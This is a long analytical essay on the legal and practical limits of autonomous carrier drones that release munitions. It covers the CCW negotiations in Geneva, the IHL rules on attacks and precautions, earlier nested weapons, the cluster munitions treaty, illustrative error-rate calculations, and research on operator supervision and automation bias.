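One of the four limits in the second measure, on the number of engagements, was no longer in the text by early in the final week. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt were among those who asked for it back, according to the United Nations. The limits on duration and area evidently remained, since the ICRC remarked that they set no maximum time or size. The ICRC also wanted more specific wording on types of targets.

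On 3 September In den Bosch said that one of the measures now followed, in essence, the wording of the Group's 2023 report. That report called for limits on types of targets and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation, but did not mention the number of engagements. The measure therefore probably kept general limits on targets, duration and area but lost the limit on the number of engagements. Delegations negotiated for another day and a half and may have restored it.

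Some delegations evidently thought that "scale" already covered the number of engagements. The ICRC replied that a number gives users useful, concrete guidance. The ICRC has the better argument for carrier drones, because more mistakes are possible with twenty munitions than with two, even when the area and hours are the same. A numerical limit would also make it matter in practice whether a carrier and its munitions count as one system or several. A limit of two engagements per system would allow a carrier with ten munitions only two strikes if they all count as one system, but would not limit the carrier's total if each munition counts as its own system.

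On targets, the ICRC asked to bring back earlier wording that limited autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature". A tank or an air-defence launcher is military by nature. A school in which soldiers have set up a headquarters is a military objective only through its use, and may be civilian again by the time a weapon arrives. The ICRC argued that this limit makes autonomous weapons much less likely to strike something protected. The launcher mission would meet this condition, while a weapon that attacks any moving vehicle would not. However, the condition protects civilian objects better than it protects bystanders, because a launcher parked in a schoolyard is still military by nature.

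In den Bosch also removed the December draft's paragraph against states making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. It matters for carriers because companies sell the aircraft, the munitions and the software separately, and a rule that covers only use does not apply to any of the sellers.

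### How early the human decision may come

Between December and September, the phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement". Israel had asked for a change because the older phrase, read as a single concept, might imply that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Britain supported the new order, arguing that armed forces control weapons partly through technical and organisational means, but that humans must make the legal judgement.

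On either view, the people who act at the first three decision points of the launcher mission could have done enough. One proposed edit would have reversed that result by requiring people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore called this unworkable, citing air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. The objection is a good one for air defence, but a carrier drone flies for hours. Its operators have time to intervene but may lose the radio link they need to do so, and commanders know this before launch.

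The ICRC took a position in between, saying that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. Losing the link therefore would not make the launcher mission unlawful, but the commander would need to have foreseen and limited what the drones might do to whatever is near a launcher. This is a better test than one based only on the radio link because it gives different answers for the empty valley and the villages.

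On 4 September, Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, stated for the record that, in its reading, the measure on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human authorised earlier. It added that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use.

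This seems to be a correct reading of the measure, at least in its December form, which only forbade the system to change its parameters significantly. But it does not show that an authorisation is adequate, because a commander could authorise a weapon to search a whole province for a week and the weapon would still be within its parameters. Navigation and self-protection are also easier cases than choosing whom to attack, although Türkiye's wording is not limited to them.

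The text under discussion let humans exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh worried that under this kind of reading human involvement could become remote or a formality. It wanted a human to judge the anticipated effects and the circumstances of the attack, rather than make a general legal assessment. The approvals in the schoolyard case would not meet that requirement, because none concerned the launcher's new position.

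Delegations also disagreed about whether states must take all the measures. Canada regarded the measures as dependent on context, and did not consider them existing obligations or a list that must be applied in full. The ICRC said that every autonomous weapon requires all of them, with only the details varying. It argued that the measures are already so general that making them optional would make them meaningless. This argument is persuasive for limits on area and time, because a weapon that selects its own targets without either limit would be almost impossible to defend under any position expressed in Geneva.

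Russia would leave even more to individual states. At the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, in the week after the report's adoption, it called human control an important element in complying with the law but said that states should decide on its forms and methods. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia's reasons, which are that it considers existing law fully applicable, sees no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. If each state chose its own form of control, Russia could say that a V2U without a radio is under human control because someone loaded its target profile and launched it, and other states would have no agreed standard for disputing this.

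### Whether the rules should bind

The United States prefers rules that are not legally binding. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States, Russia and others oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient. The American delegate was nevertheless fairly positive about the September text and thought it a robust enough basis for further work. His main concern was that the text should state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that is not law, since the participating states belong to different treaties. This concern fits the American preference, because a government can accept quite detailed guidance on good practice if nobody can later present it as an obligation.

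Türkiye's reasons were similar. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it insisted that the word "must" in the text binds each state only to its existing obligations. It also said that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that the report should not require states to share source code or training data.

Ukraine endorsed the overall text and opposed deleting whole paragraphs, even though it depends on drones for its survival. According to the United Nations, Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should" for measures against bias, because it regards them as part of the precautions that the law already requires. It also wanted tests to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. For a carrier drone, those would include hours of jamming and a release in the wrong place.

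Supporters of a treaty argue that voluntary measures leave too much to each government. At the preparatory meeting, Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Stop Killer Robots (2025), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, urged states to describe the weapons broadly, so that prohibitions and positive obligations would cover the full range of dangers from growing autonomy. It wants a treaty to reject automated killing and preserve meaningful human control.

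Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, also asked states to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the section on legal reviews, testing and training. Those words imply that the section's requirements are not legal obligations, and the campaign wanted the requirements to become binding. Its two requests make each other harder to achieve. States can accept a broad description fairly easily while the measures attached to it are voluntary, but they have more reason to get their own weapons excluded as the measures become more binding.

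Support for negotiations grew during the talks. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such countries, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Those 66 are about half of the treaty's 128 parties, and states that are ready to negotiate on the text may not accept a ban.

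### The November Review Conference

The Group's report recommended that the Review Conference, a meeting of all the treaty's parties, consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the Group's work would continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol to the treaty. It told the preparatory meeting that more discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes, and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion.

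On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC urged states to act without delay so that humans keep meaningful control when force is used. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument at the conference's halfway point (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That was not enough, because the conference decides by consensus.

On 21 November the conference gave the Group two more years, this time to draft an instrument, but did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, emphasises that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this failure to American and Russian opposition.

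The result is still a modest advance on the old mandate, under which the Group could only formulate elements. Delegates drafting an instrument will find it harder to leave open whether the measures are cumulative, or whether a limit applies to each munition or to the carrier's whole load. But they could also draft for two years and produce only a declaration.

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as some did for cluster munitions. The UN General Assembly does not need consensus. In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons, and a year later 166 voted for another, with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. These resolutions are not binding, and voting for one is much easier for a government than giving up a weapon. Russia, which launches the V2U, says that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive,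 and it could decline to join a treaty that others wrote. The treaty would then not bind Russia, though it might restrain many future buyers of carrier drones.

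## How much one human authorisation can cover

Existing law already limits how much a commander can approve at once, whatever happens to the Geneva text. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, to which Russia and Ukraine are parties but the United States is not. Under these rules, most of an attacker's duties apply to each "attack". A single legal judgement at dawn might therefore cover everything a carrier's munitions strike that morning if the strikes together count as one attack, but if each strike is a separate attack, somebody has to judge each one.

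### What counts as one attack

Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, and sets no maximum size. Article 51 prohibits disproportionate attacks and attacks that are not, or cannot be, directed at a specific military objective. Article 57 assigns the main precautions, such as verifying targets, to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the launcher mission, these are the commander and the planners, because nobody decides anything after the carrier leaves.

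One attack can include several explosions and several targets. The organisation Article 36 accepts this, but insisted in remarks to CCW delegates that an attack must be "bounded in time and space" so that a commander can gather and weigh the information needed for a lawful decision (Article 36, 2015).

In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36 (2016) explains why, like Roff and Moyes, it wants people to make legal judgements at the tactical level. If people judged only a whole campaign, they might approve it because its overall results looked acceptable, even though some of its strikes would be unlawful by themselves. For example, a week of strikes on air defences across a province might cause little civilian harm in total but include a strike on a launcher in a hospital car park that brings almost no military gain.

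When crews have to find targets themselves, their reports and requests break a campaign into smaller decisions. Software that finds targets removes the practical need for those decisions, and so could lead to the broader meaning of "attack" that Roff and Moyes feared. Article 36 adds that national weapon reviews can't solve the problem, because reviewers would apply legal tests that the weapon itself was weakening. This slightly overstates the difficulty, since reviewers could approve a weapon only for a certain area and duration. But to set those limits they would need some idea of how large an attack may be, which the Protocol does not provide.

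### Two strikes 40 km apart

Suppose the commander approves both strikes in one order. The carrier flies at 100 km/h and releases one munition near a village in the north of the marked area. After another 24 minutes, 40 km further south, it releases the second over empty fields. Each munition finds and destroys a launcher.

The single order and shared purpose suggest one attack, but the different places and times point to two, because what the commander knows about the fields doesn't help them judge the danger to the village.

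The Protocol's closest rule on how much one authorisation can cover is Article 51(5)(a). It forbids treating several clearly separate military objectives as one when bombarding a town or other area with a similar concentration of civilians. The drafters were mainly concerned with area bombing, and the rule does not cover open country. Still, it shows that an attacker cannot always merge targets for convenience.

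The number of attacks makes little difference to verification. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", in the plural, so the commander has to consider both launchers even if there is only one attack.

Whether strikes count as one attack or several matters more for proportionality, because it determines which military gains an attacker may weigh against which deaths. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) discusses a plan to stop an advancing army by destroying every bridge over a river. Destroying one bridge achieves little if the others still stand, so planners may assess the operation as a whole. The same reasoning could apply to two launchers if both cover a gap through which aircraft are about to fly.

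If destroying either launcher would be worthwhile by itself, the comparison with the bridges fails. A commander who pooled the strikes could use the gain from the strike in the empty fields to excuse deaths in the village. One useful test is whether the commander would still want one strike if the other had been called off. In the launcher mission the commander would, since the order was to hit any launcher that the drones found. It is therefore better to treat the strikes as two attacks when assessing proportionality.

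The ICRC's approach depends less on counting. It says that users of an autonomous weapon must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. One order could then cover both launchers, but only if the commander had properly considered a strike near the village as well as one in the fields.

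### Approving a large operation in advance

Defenders of broad authorisations can reply that commanders have always approved large operations. An offensive may involve hundreds of strikes, and no general examines each one. Quéguiner, a former legal adviser at the ICRC, accepts much of this. He reports the argument that a coordinated operation needs discipline and speed, so it can't pause while every tank driver or pilot weighs the expected military advantage against the harm to civilians.

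But in his view, orders issued before an attack can never be final, and those who carry them out cannot simply assume that the planners were right. If a tank driver is about to fire at a bridge and sees that fleeing civilians have taken shelter under it, the driver must at least suspend the attack until the civilians can leave or someone confirms the order.

A general can lawfully approve an offensive without knowing every detail, partly because many other people, such as tank drivers, will see the targets later and can stop. The commander of a launcher mission approves fewer strikes, but nobody will see the targets later and be able to stop the attack, which weakens the comparison between the two.

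Software could do some of the driver's work. In 2023, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that states seem to agree that IHL lets people use autonomous functions to support, inform and carry out parts of the judgements it requires. It also found wide agreement that such reliance has limits, partly because some rules address humans specifically. A munition could be designed to break off when its camera detects a crowd, as the driver does, but it would not respond to a reason to stop that its designers had not anticipated.

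The 2003 Iraq war offers some evidence about approving strikes before a target is found. According to reports that Quéguiner cites, American estimates of civilian harm usually worked fairly well for targets planned in advance. When targets appeared suddenly, staff had too little time for precise estimates, and the bombing was often disproportionate. In the launcher mission, nobody makes even a hurried estimate after the software finds a target.

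When several objectives offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires attackers to choose the one that seems least dangerous to civilians. If the area contains three launchers, two drones will probably attack the first two they find. The rule applies only when a choice is possible, and a commander who doesn't know where the launchers are may not have one. A choice may be possible if the drones can detect all three, but they won't account for the difference in danger unless someone has programmed them to compare the launchers' surroundings.

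One authorisation can therefore cover several strikes, but only those whose circumstances the commander can assess beforehand.

### Whether the duty to cancel needs a working link

Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC also lists this duty as customary law, which binds states that have not joined the Protocol.

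The duty can apply even after someone has fired. Quéguiner gives an example from NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. A pilot who had launched a guided weapon at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods, where it exploded harmlessly. In another case, NATO planners began to doubt that a convoy they had been attacking was military. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes while a slower aircraft took a closer look, and cancelled it when they learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles. In both cases someone could see the target and still divert the weapon or stop the attack.

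This does not mean that every weapon needs a radio link. McFarland points out in *Minimum levels of human intervention* that people often tolerate weapons they cannot stop, such as missiles that cannot be guided in flight and mines left unsupervised for long periods. The words "becomes apparent" also suggest that the duty begins only when someone learns of the problem.

Article 36 reads the rule more strictly and says there should be a capacity to cancel or suspend an attack, though it says only that a system operating for longer "may" need some means of timely intervention. The two views are fairly close for a missile that flies for one minute, because little can become apparent in that time, but they differ more for a carrier that flies for hours.

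A long flight also affects the earlier duty to verify the target. Quéguiner cites the legal scholar Jorge Urbina's view that if time passes between planning and attack, attackers must update their information to check that the target is still military. A commander who knows that this will be impossible needs better grounds for launching.

Suppose that two hours into the launcher mission, a reconnaissance report shows families camping around one of the launchers. Once headquarters knows this, the commander must try to cancel the attack, but the drones cannot receive the order. The law can hardly require the impossible, so failing to stop the attack may not be a violation. But the commander chose a weapon that could not be recalled, knowing that such news might arrive, so it matters whether another method was feasible.

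Quéguiner argues that armed forces have no duty to buy the most precise weapons, but must use any they already own when practically possible. By the same reasoning, a unit with a relay aircraft that could keep the link open would need a good reason not to fly it. A unit without one could still launch, but only if it had little reason to think it would have to recall the drones.

The crew also has duties before the link fails. Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including movements before any fighting, so it applies to the carrier's flight even if the attack begins only at release. If the radio works for the first 200 km, the crew should keep checking for news and turn the carrier back if necessary.

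The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* suggests that attackers may sometimes meet their duties, including the duty to cancel an attack, by relying on the weapon system. An automatic abort might fulfil that duty on the open sea, but a village presents too many possible reasons to cancel for planners to list them all.

### Older weapons that release other weapons

Armed forces have used nested weapons for decades, so a sceptic might doubt that carrier drones raise any new legal problem. One precedent is the Mk 60 CAPTOR (short for "encapsulated torpedo"), the US Navy's standard anti-submarine mine during the Cold War. According to Military Periscope, aircraft or submarines laid these mines in a barrier pattern in deep water, and each contained a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures. The VP-4 Association, a group connected with a US Navy patrol squadron, says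 the mine detected a passing submarine with passive sonar and released a Mk 46 torpedo, which tracked the submarine by sound until it hit.

CAPTOR was a clear case of nested autonomy because no person acted after the mine was laid. The U.S. Navy's *US Navy Mines* (2025) no longer lists it among in-service mines, but the navy is developing a successor, Hammerhead, that also detects passing submarines and launches a torpedo at them.

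CAPTOR could wait a long time with little danger to civilians because it attacked only submerged targets, which rarely carry civilians. It could still have hit a neutral country's submarine.

The CBU-97, an American bomb, has even more stages. An aircraft drops the bomb, which opens and releases ten canisters on parachutes. Each canister throws out four disc-shaped warheads with infrared sensors. A warhead that detects a hot vehicle fires a slug of metal down at it. One bomb covers an area of about 150 by 365 metres, and a B-1B bomber could carry 30 bombs, or 1,200 warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Devastating Impact of Sensor Fuzed Weapons* (1998).

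The aircrew do not choose which vehicle each warhead hits, but their information has little time to become outdated. In a typical drop from about 90 metres, the bomb opens after roughly one second and the canisters hang from their parachutes for about eight seconds. Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, reports that a warhead destroys itself within eight seconds of launch if it finds no target. Over the total of about 17 seconds, a vehicle moving at 40 km/h would cover less than 200 metres.

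These narrow limits did not prevent civilian harm. Human Rights Watch (2016) documented at least six Saudi-led coalition airstrikes in Yemen that used the CBU-105, a version of the bomb with a guidance kit. One strike injured a woman and two children in their homes in the port of Hodaida. In at least three attacks, warheads were still attached to canisters on the ground, despite a claimed reliability above 99 per cent. Researchers found no evidence of armoured vehicles at the strike sites. A small search area offers little protection if the aircrew choose an area where civilians live.

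Nesting one weapon inside another is not new, and it does not make a weapon unlawful. But a carrier mission over land can combine hours of delay with a search of 100 square kilometres, about 1,800 times the area that one CBU-97 covers, and neither CAPTOR nor the CBU-97 is a precedent for that combination. CAPTOR waited a long time, but for a very narrow type of target and in a place with almost no civilians. The CBU-97 searches a small area for seconds.

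### Whether the cluster munitions treaty reaches carrier drones

States have already written one treaty that depends on how many weapons another weapon releases. The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) agreed in Dublin to ban munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each. Article 2(2)(c) makes an exception for a munition that has all five of these features, "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects" and the dangers of unexploded submunitions:

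1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each can detect and engage a single target object, and its designers intended it to do so.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out and leaves the submunition inoperable.

A munition with only four of the features is still a cluster munition, as the Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* explains.

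The German SMArt 155 artillery shell meets all five conditions. It releases two submunitions, each weighing about 6–7 kg according to Jenzen-Jones. They descend by parachute and search 35,000 square metres with infrared sensors and radar. A submunition that finds nothing destroys itself, and if that fails, its battery runs down. The CBU-97 has the required sensors and safety features, but its 40 warheads, at about 3.4 kg each, are too many and too light.

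The exception limits the number of submunitions and requires each one to aim at a single object. It does not limit how long or how large an area each one can search, presumably because a submunition on a parachute can search only briefly. A small drone could have all five features the exception requires and still search for an hour. The exception also does not require the submunition to distinguish a tank from a civilian lorry. Jenzen-Jones says that older sensor-fuzed models still in service have only a limited ability to tell military from civilian vehicles.

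The ban probably does not apply to a reusable carrier. A cluster munition must be a "munition", a term the treaty does not define, and an aircraft that releases its load and returns for another looks more like a bomber than a munition. The Cluster Munition Coalition says that the treaty does not ban any delivery systems, such as aircraft and warships.

The treaty has a separate rule for explosive bomblets released from dispensers fixed to an aircraft. A drone with its own motor and propellers is not a bomblet, because Article 2 defines a bomblet as "not self-propelled". Without that definition, the rule would be the natural way to include a reusable carrier.

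A one-way carrier designed to release its drones and then crash into a target itself is a harder case, because it is much more like a munition. The definition of a submunition, unlike that of a bomblet, does not exclude self-propelled devices, so such a carrier could be a cluster munition unless it had all five features of the exception.

These definitions could produce odd results. A one-way carrier with two 3.5 kg attack drones might fall under the ban because the drones are too light for the exception, while a reusable carrier with 40 of the same drones would probably be lawful under this treaty. The treaty's parties could interpret it more broadly based on its purpose, but they would struggle to reconcile that reading with the words "not self-propelled". It would be clearer to write a numerical limit into a new instrument on autonomous weapons, as the ICRC and others proposed in Geneva.

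The effect on current users would be small in any case. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts 112 parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions and reports that Russia and Ukraine, which are not parties, have used cluster munitions in their war. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first party to withdraw.

### An illustrative example of delay and number

The speeds and error rates in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. A carrier takes three hours to fly 300 km at 100 km/h. A launcher driving at 40 km/h for those three hours could be 120 km away when the carrier arrives. Real launchers stop, hide and follow roads, so most would move much less. But civilians also move, so information about an area can become outdated even if the launcher stays where it was.

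If the radio link lasts for the first 200 km, the commander can check the latest intelligence at that point and confirm or cancel the mission. The remaining flight takes one hour, and the launcher can move at most 40 km in that time. This late check reduces the delay by two-thirds without requiring a link in the jammed area.

Suppose that each munition has a 2 per cent chance of making a wrongful strike and that the errors are independent, so one munition's mistake does not make another's more likely. The chance that *n* munitions make no wrongful strikes is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 4 per cent for 2 munitions, 33 per cent for 20 and 87 per cent for 100. A wrongful strike can therefore be very likely in a large release even when the risk from each munition seems tolerable.

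The errors of real munitions would not be fully independent if they all ran the same software. Suppose the entire 2 per cent error rate comes from one hidden fault that makes every munition mistake grain lorries for launchers in certain light. The light is different on 98 per cent of missions and nothing goes wrong, but on the other 2 per cent all 100 munitions may attack lorries.

The shared fault reduces the chance of at least one wrongful strike from 87 to 2 per cent, but the average number of wrongful strikes is still two per mission, and disasters become far more likely. The chance that ten or more of the 100 munitions go wrong is about 1 in 29,000 with independent errors and 1 in 50 with the shared fault. Real systems would probably have both kinds of error, such as a dirty lens on one drone and a gap in the training images used for all of them.

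Drift in the carrier's navigation is another shared error, because it puts all the munitions in the wrong place even if they use different recognition software.

The 2 per cent figure also depends on the size of the search area and the breadth of the target profile. Suppose a munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher and examines 200 vehicles in a square 10 km wide. Its chance of a wrongful strike is about 2 per cent. If planners widen the square to 20 km and traffic is equally dense, the munition may examine 800 vehicles, and the chance rises to about 8 per cent. If they instead keep the smaller square but use a broader target profile that matches one civilian vehicle in 1,000, the chance rises to 18 per cent. Article 36 similarly told delegates that users have less control over a weapon that works for longer, over a wider area, with broader indicators or among more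 objects that resemble its targets.

The four limits therefore reduce different risks:

| Limit | Risk it mainly reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The munition searches places that nobody assessed and encounters more civilian objects | Civilians may enter the area after the assessment |
| Time | The commander's information becomes outdated | The profile may be wrong from the first minute |
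| Number | Many wrongful strikes follow from one approval or one shared fault | Each strike is as likely to be wrong as before |
| Target type | The munition mistakes a civilian object for a target | Civilians may be standing beside a real launcher |

None of these limits fully protects people beside a real launcher. The ICRC therefore also wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The launcher mission could meet that condition in a desert or a large closed training area, but in few other places on land.

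A time limit should also start from the last time a person checked what was in the area. If that check was three hours before release and planners count a 30-minute search limit from release, the drones can act on information that is three and a half hours old.

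## Whether a supervisor can stop a strike in time

A person who checks the target just before the drone dives could make up for an authorisation that is several hours old. Suppose the jamming lifts during the launcher mission, so an operator at headquarters can watch each drone's camera and call off its attack. This veto will stop a wrongful strike only if the link works, the picture shows that something is wrong, there is enough time to act, and the operator is paying attention. If each condition held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold about 66 per cent of the time. The real figure might be somewhat higher because some failures happen together, as when jamming both breaks the link and spoils the picture.

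### A link that runs through the carrier

When the munitions are 300 km away, the carrier is the obvious relay for their signals, but it then has to stay near them. Suppose the munitions' radios reach 15 km and the carrier heads home at 100 km/h as soon as it has released them. It will be out of range in nine minutes. If the munitions search for 20 minutes, nobody can stop them during the last 11.

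The carrier could avoid this by circling overhead, but that uses fuel it may need for the return flight and gives air defences longer to find it. If they shoot it down, every munition loses its link at once.

Shared communication links also fail without enemy interference. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes trials in which a swarm communicated over a mobile network at a US Army training site. Vehicles dropped off the network when they lost line of sight to the base station. Network faults disrupted the first hour and a half of one shift, and the team had to restart every vehicle after each network restart.

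### What an operator sees during the dive

In this hypothetical example, a munition dives at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres per second. Its camera has a 60-degree field of view, but the carrier has to fit several video streams into one link, so the operator gets a picture only 640 pixels wide.

When the drone is 500 m from the target, its video covers a strip about 580 m wide, and a standing person is about two pixels tall. The operator has 18 seconds left but cannot see whether anyone is there. At 50 m, the person is about 19 pixels tall and fairly easy to recognise, but impact is 1.8 seconds away. If the video delay, the operator's reaction and the abort command take two seconds in total, the drone needs 56 m to respond, so it hits the target before the command takes effect.

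A zoom lens would show people sooner, but it would cut out the road, where a bus might be approaching. It would be better to have a second aircraft, perhaps the carrier, film the wider scene. The munition could also circle before it dives, which would give the operator minutes instead of seconds to stop the strike.

Better recognition software can also help the operator. Recognition range in combat, which CSIS puts at 1 km, was previously 300 m. At the speed in the example, the increase lengthens the final approach from 11 seconds to 36.

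### Forty proposed strikes in five minutes

Suppose several carriers release 40 munitions, and each munition sends one proposed target to the same operator within five minutes. The operator would have an average of 7.5 seconds for each proposal.

If a proper check takes 30 seconds, one operator can check ten of 40 proposed strikes in five minutes, leaving 30 unexamined. If the munitions need approval to attack, the 30 still waiting must keep circling while their batteries run down. If they attack unless someone objects, 30 strikes go ahead unchecked, although a human is officially supervising all of them. Four operators could just about keep up if the proposals arrived evenly, but munitions released together are likely to reach the search area together and send their proposals at about the same time.

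Adding operators would also undo some of the savings in staff that make AI attractive to armed forces. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American corps with AI targeting software needed 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000.

### Experiments with swarms

The trials that Adams and colleagues describe were part of OFFSET, a swarm programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021, two commanders took turns directing a swarm through a virtual-reality headset. On the main days of the study, they had 81 to 93 real ground and air robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech.

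The commander was overloaded in 377 of 12,181 workload estimates, or about 3 per cent, but many of those estimates came from quiet periods. During the busiest 35 minutes, when visitors were watching and the commander deployed 74 real robots, the share was 16.2 per cent. The longest overload came shortly afterwards and lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. If a strike had been proposed every 7.5 seconds, 28 proposals would have arrived in that time.

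Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can command a swarm of 100 robots. Their evidence supports this for directing a mission but not for checking strikes. Coded tags stood in for enemies and non-combatants, and the robots read the tags automatically, so the commander never had to decide whether a blurred shape was a soldier. Both commanders had helped to develop the system. The researchers had to model visual workload rather than measure it, because their eye tracker did not fit with the headset. Visual workload is probably what matters most for someone checking video.

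*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the work among five roles, including a commander who follows the overall situation, an operator who gives the swarm its orders and an engineer who monitors the network and the robots' condition. A similar division would suit a carrier crew, because the person judging strikes would not also have to monitor batteries.

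A more recent experiment comes closer to the moment of release, when one aircraft on the screen suddenly becomes many. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when the number jumped by eight. Some volunteers said that increases made them feel stressed or panicked.

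Watching coloured drones is much simpler than judging a strike, and the participants were not soldiers. Still, the result is a reason to release munitions a few at a time, which would also spread out their proposals. But the first strike may warn the remaining targets.

Stress may also peak just when the supervisor has to step in. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 18 volunteers, stress was higher when a task failed and the volunteer had to give new instructions than when the swarm completed its tasks unaided.

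### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, when hesitation could be fatal. But in 30 days the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft in 11 engagements.

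Drones searching for launchers among civilian traffic would face a similar imbalance, with a few real targets and thousands of objects they must not hit.

The shootdowns cannot fairly be blamed on trust alone. The Defense Science Board also found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had worked very badly, and that batteries received little information from other radars. Some had weak links even to their own battalion headquarters. An attentive operator might therefore have had no good reason to doubt the software. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* describes a mix of human and machine failures, while Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) emphasises flaws in how the armed forces buy and develop software.

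The laboratory recommended more effective operator control and asked whether crews needed more expertise, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The board also wanted more operator control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

Human judgement can also make things worse. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

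### When people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, about as long as the operator has for each of the 40 strikes. They then received randomly right or wrong advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

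Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. People also switched more often when the task was harder. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake, but the pattern suggests that a little knowledge can make people too trusting. This matters because CSIS reports that Ukrainian soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day. A course that short may not teach them when the software fails.

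More thorough training might help. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 original participants of similar age who had attended university. When the AI was wrong on the easier images, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the others, after adjusting for differences such as AI background. The raw rates, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower, apparently because they also include trials in which the AI was right.

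The cadets were no better than the other group at accepting correct advice. Both groups "rejected" it in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer was already correct, so they had nothing to change.

The cadets differed from the public in more than training, so the experiment does not prove that training caused the improvement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives that explanation some support, because it found weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own field. But the Patriot crews were also specialists, and their training had taught them to trust the software.

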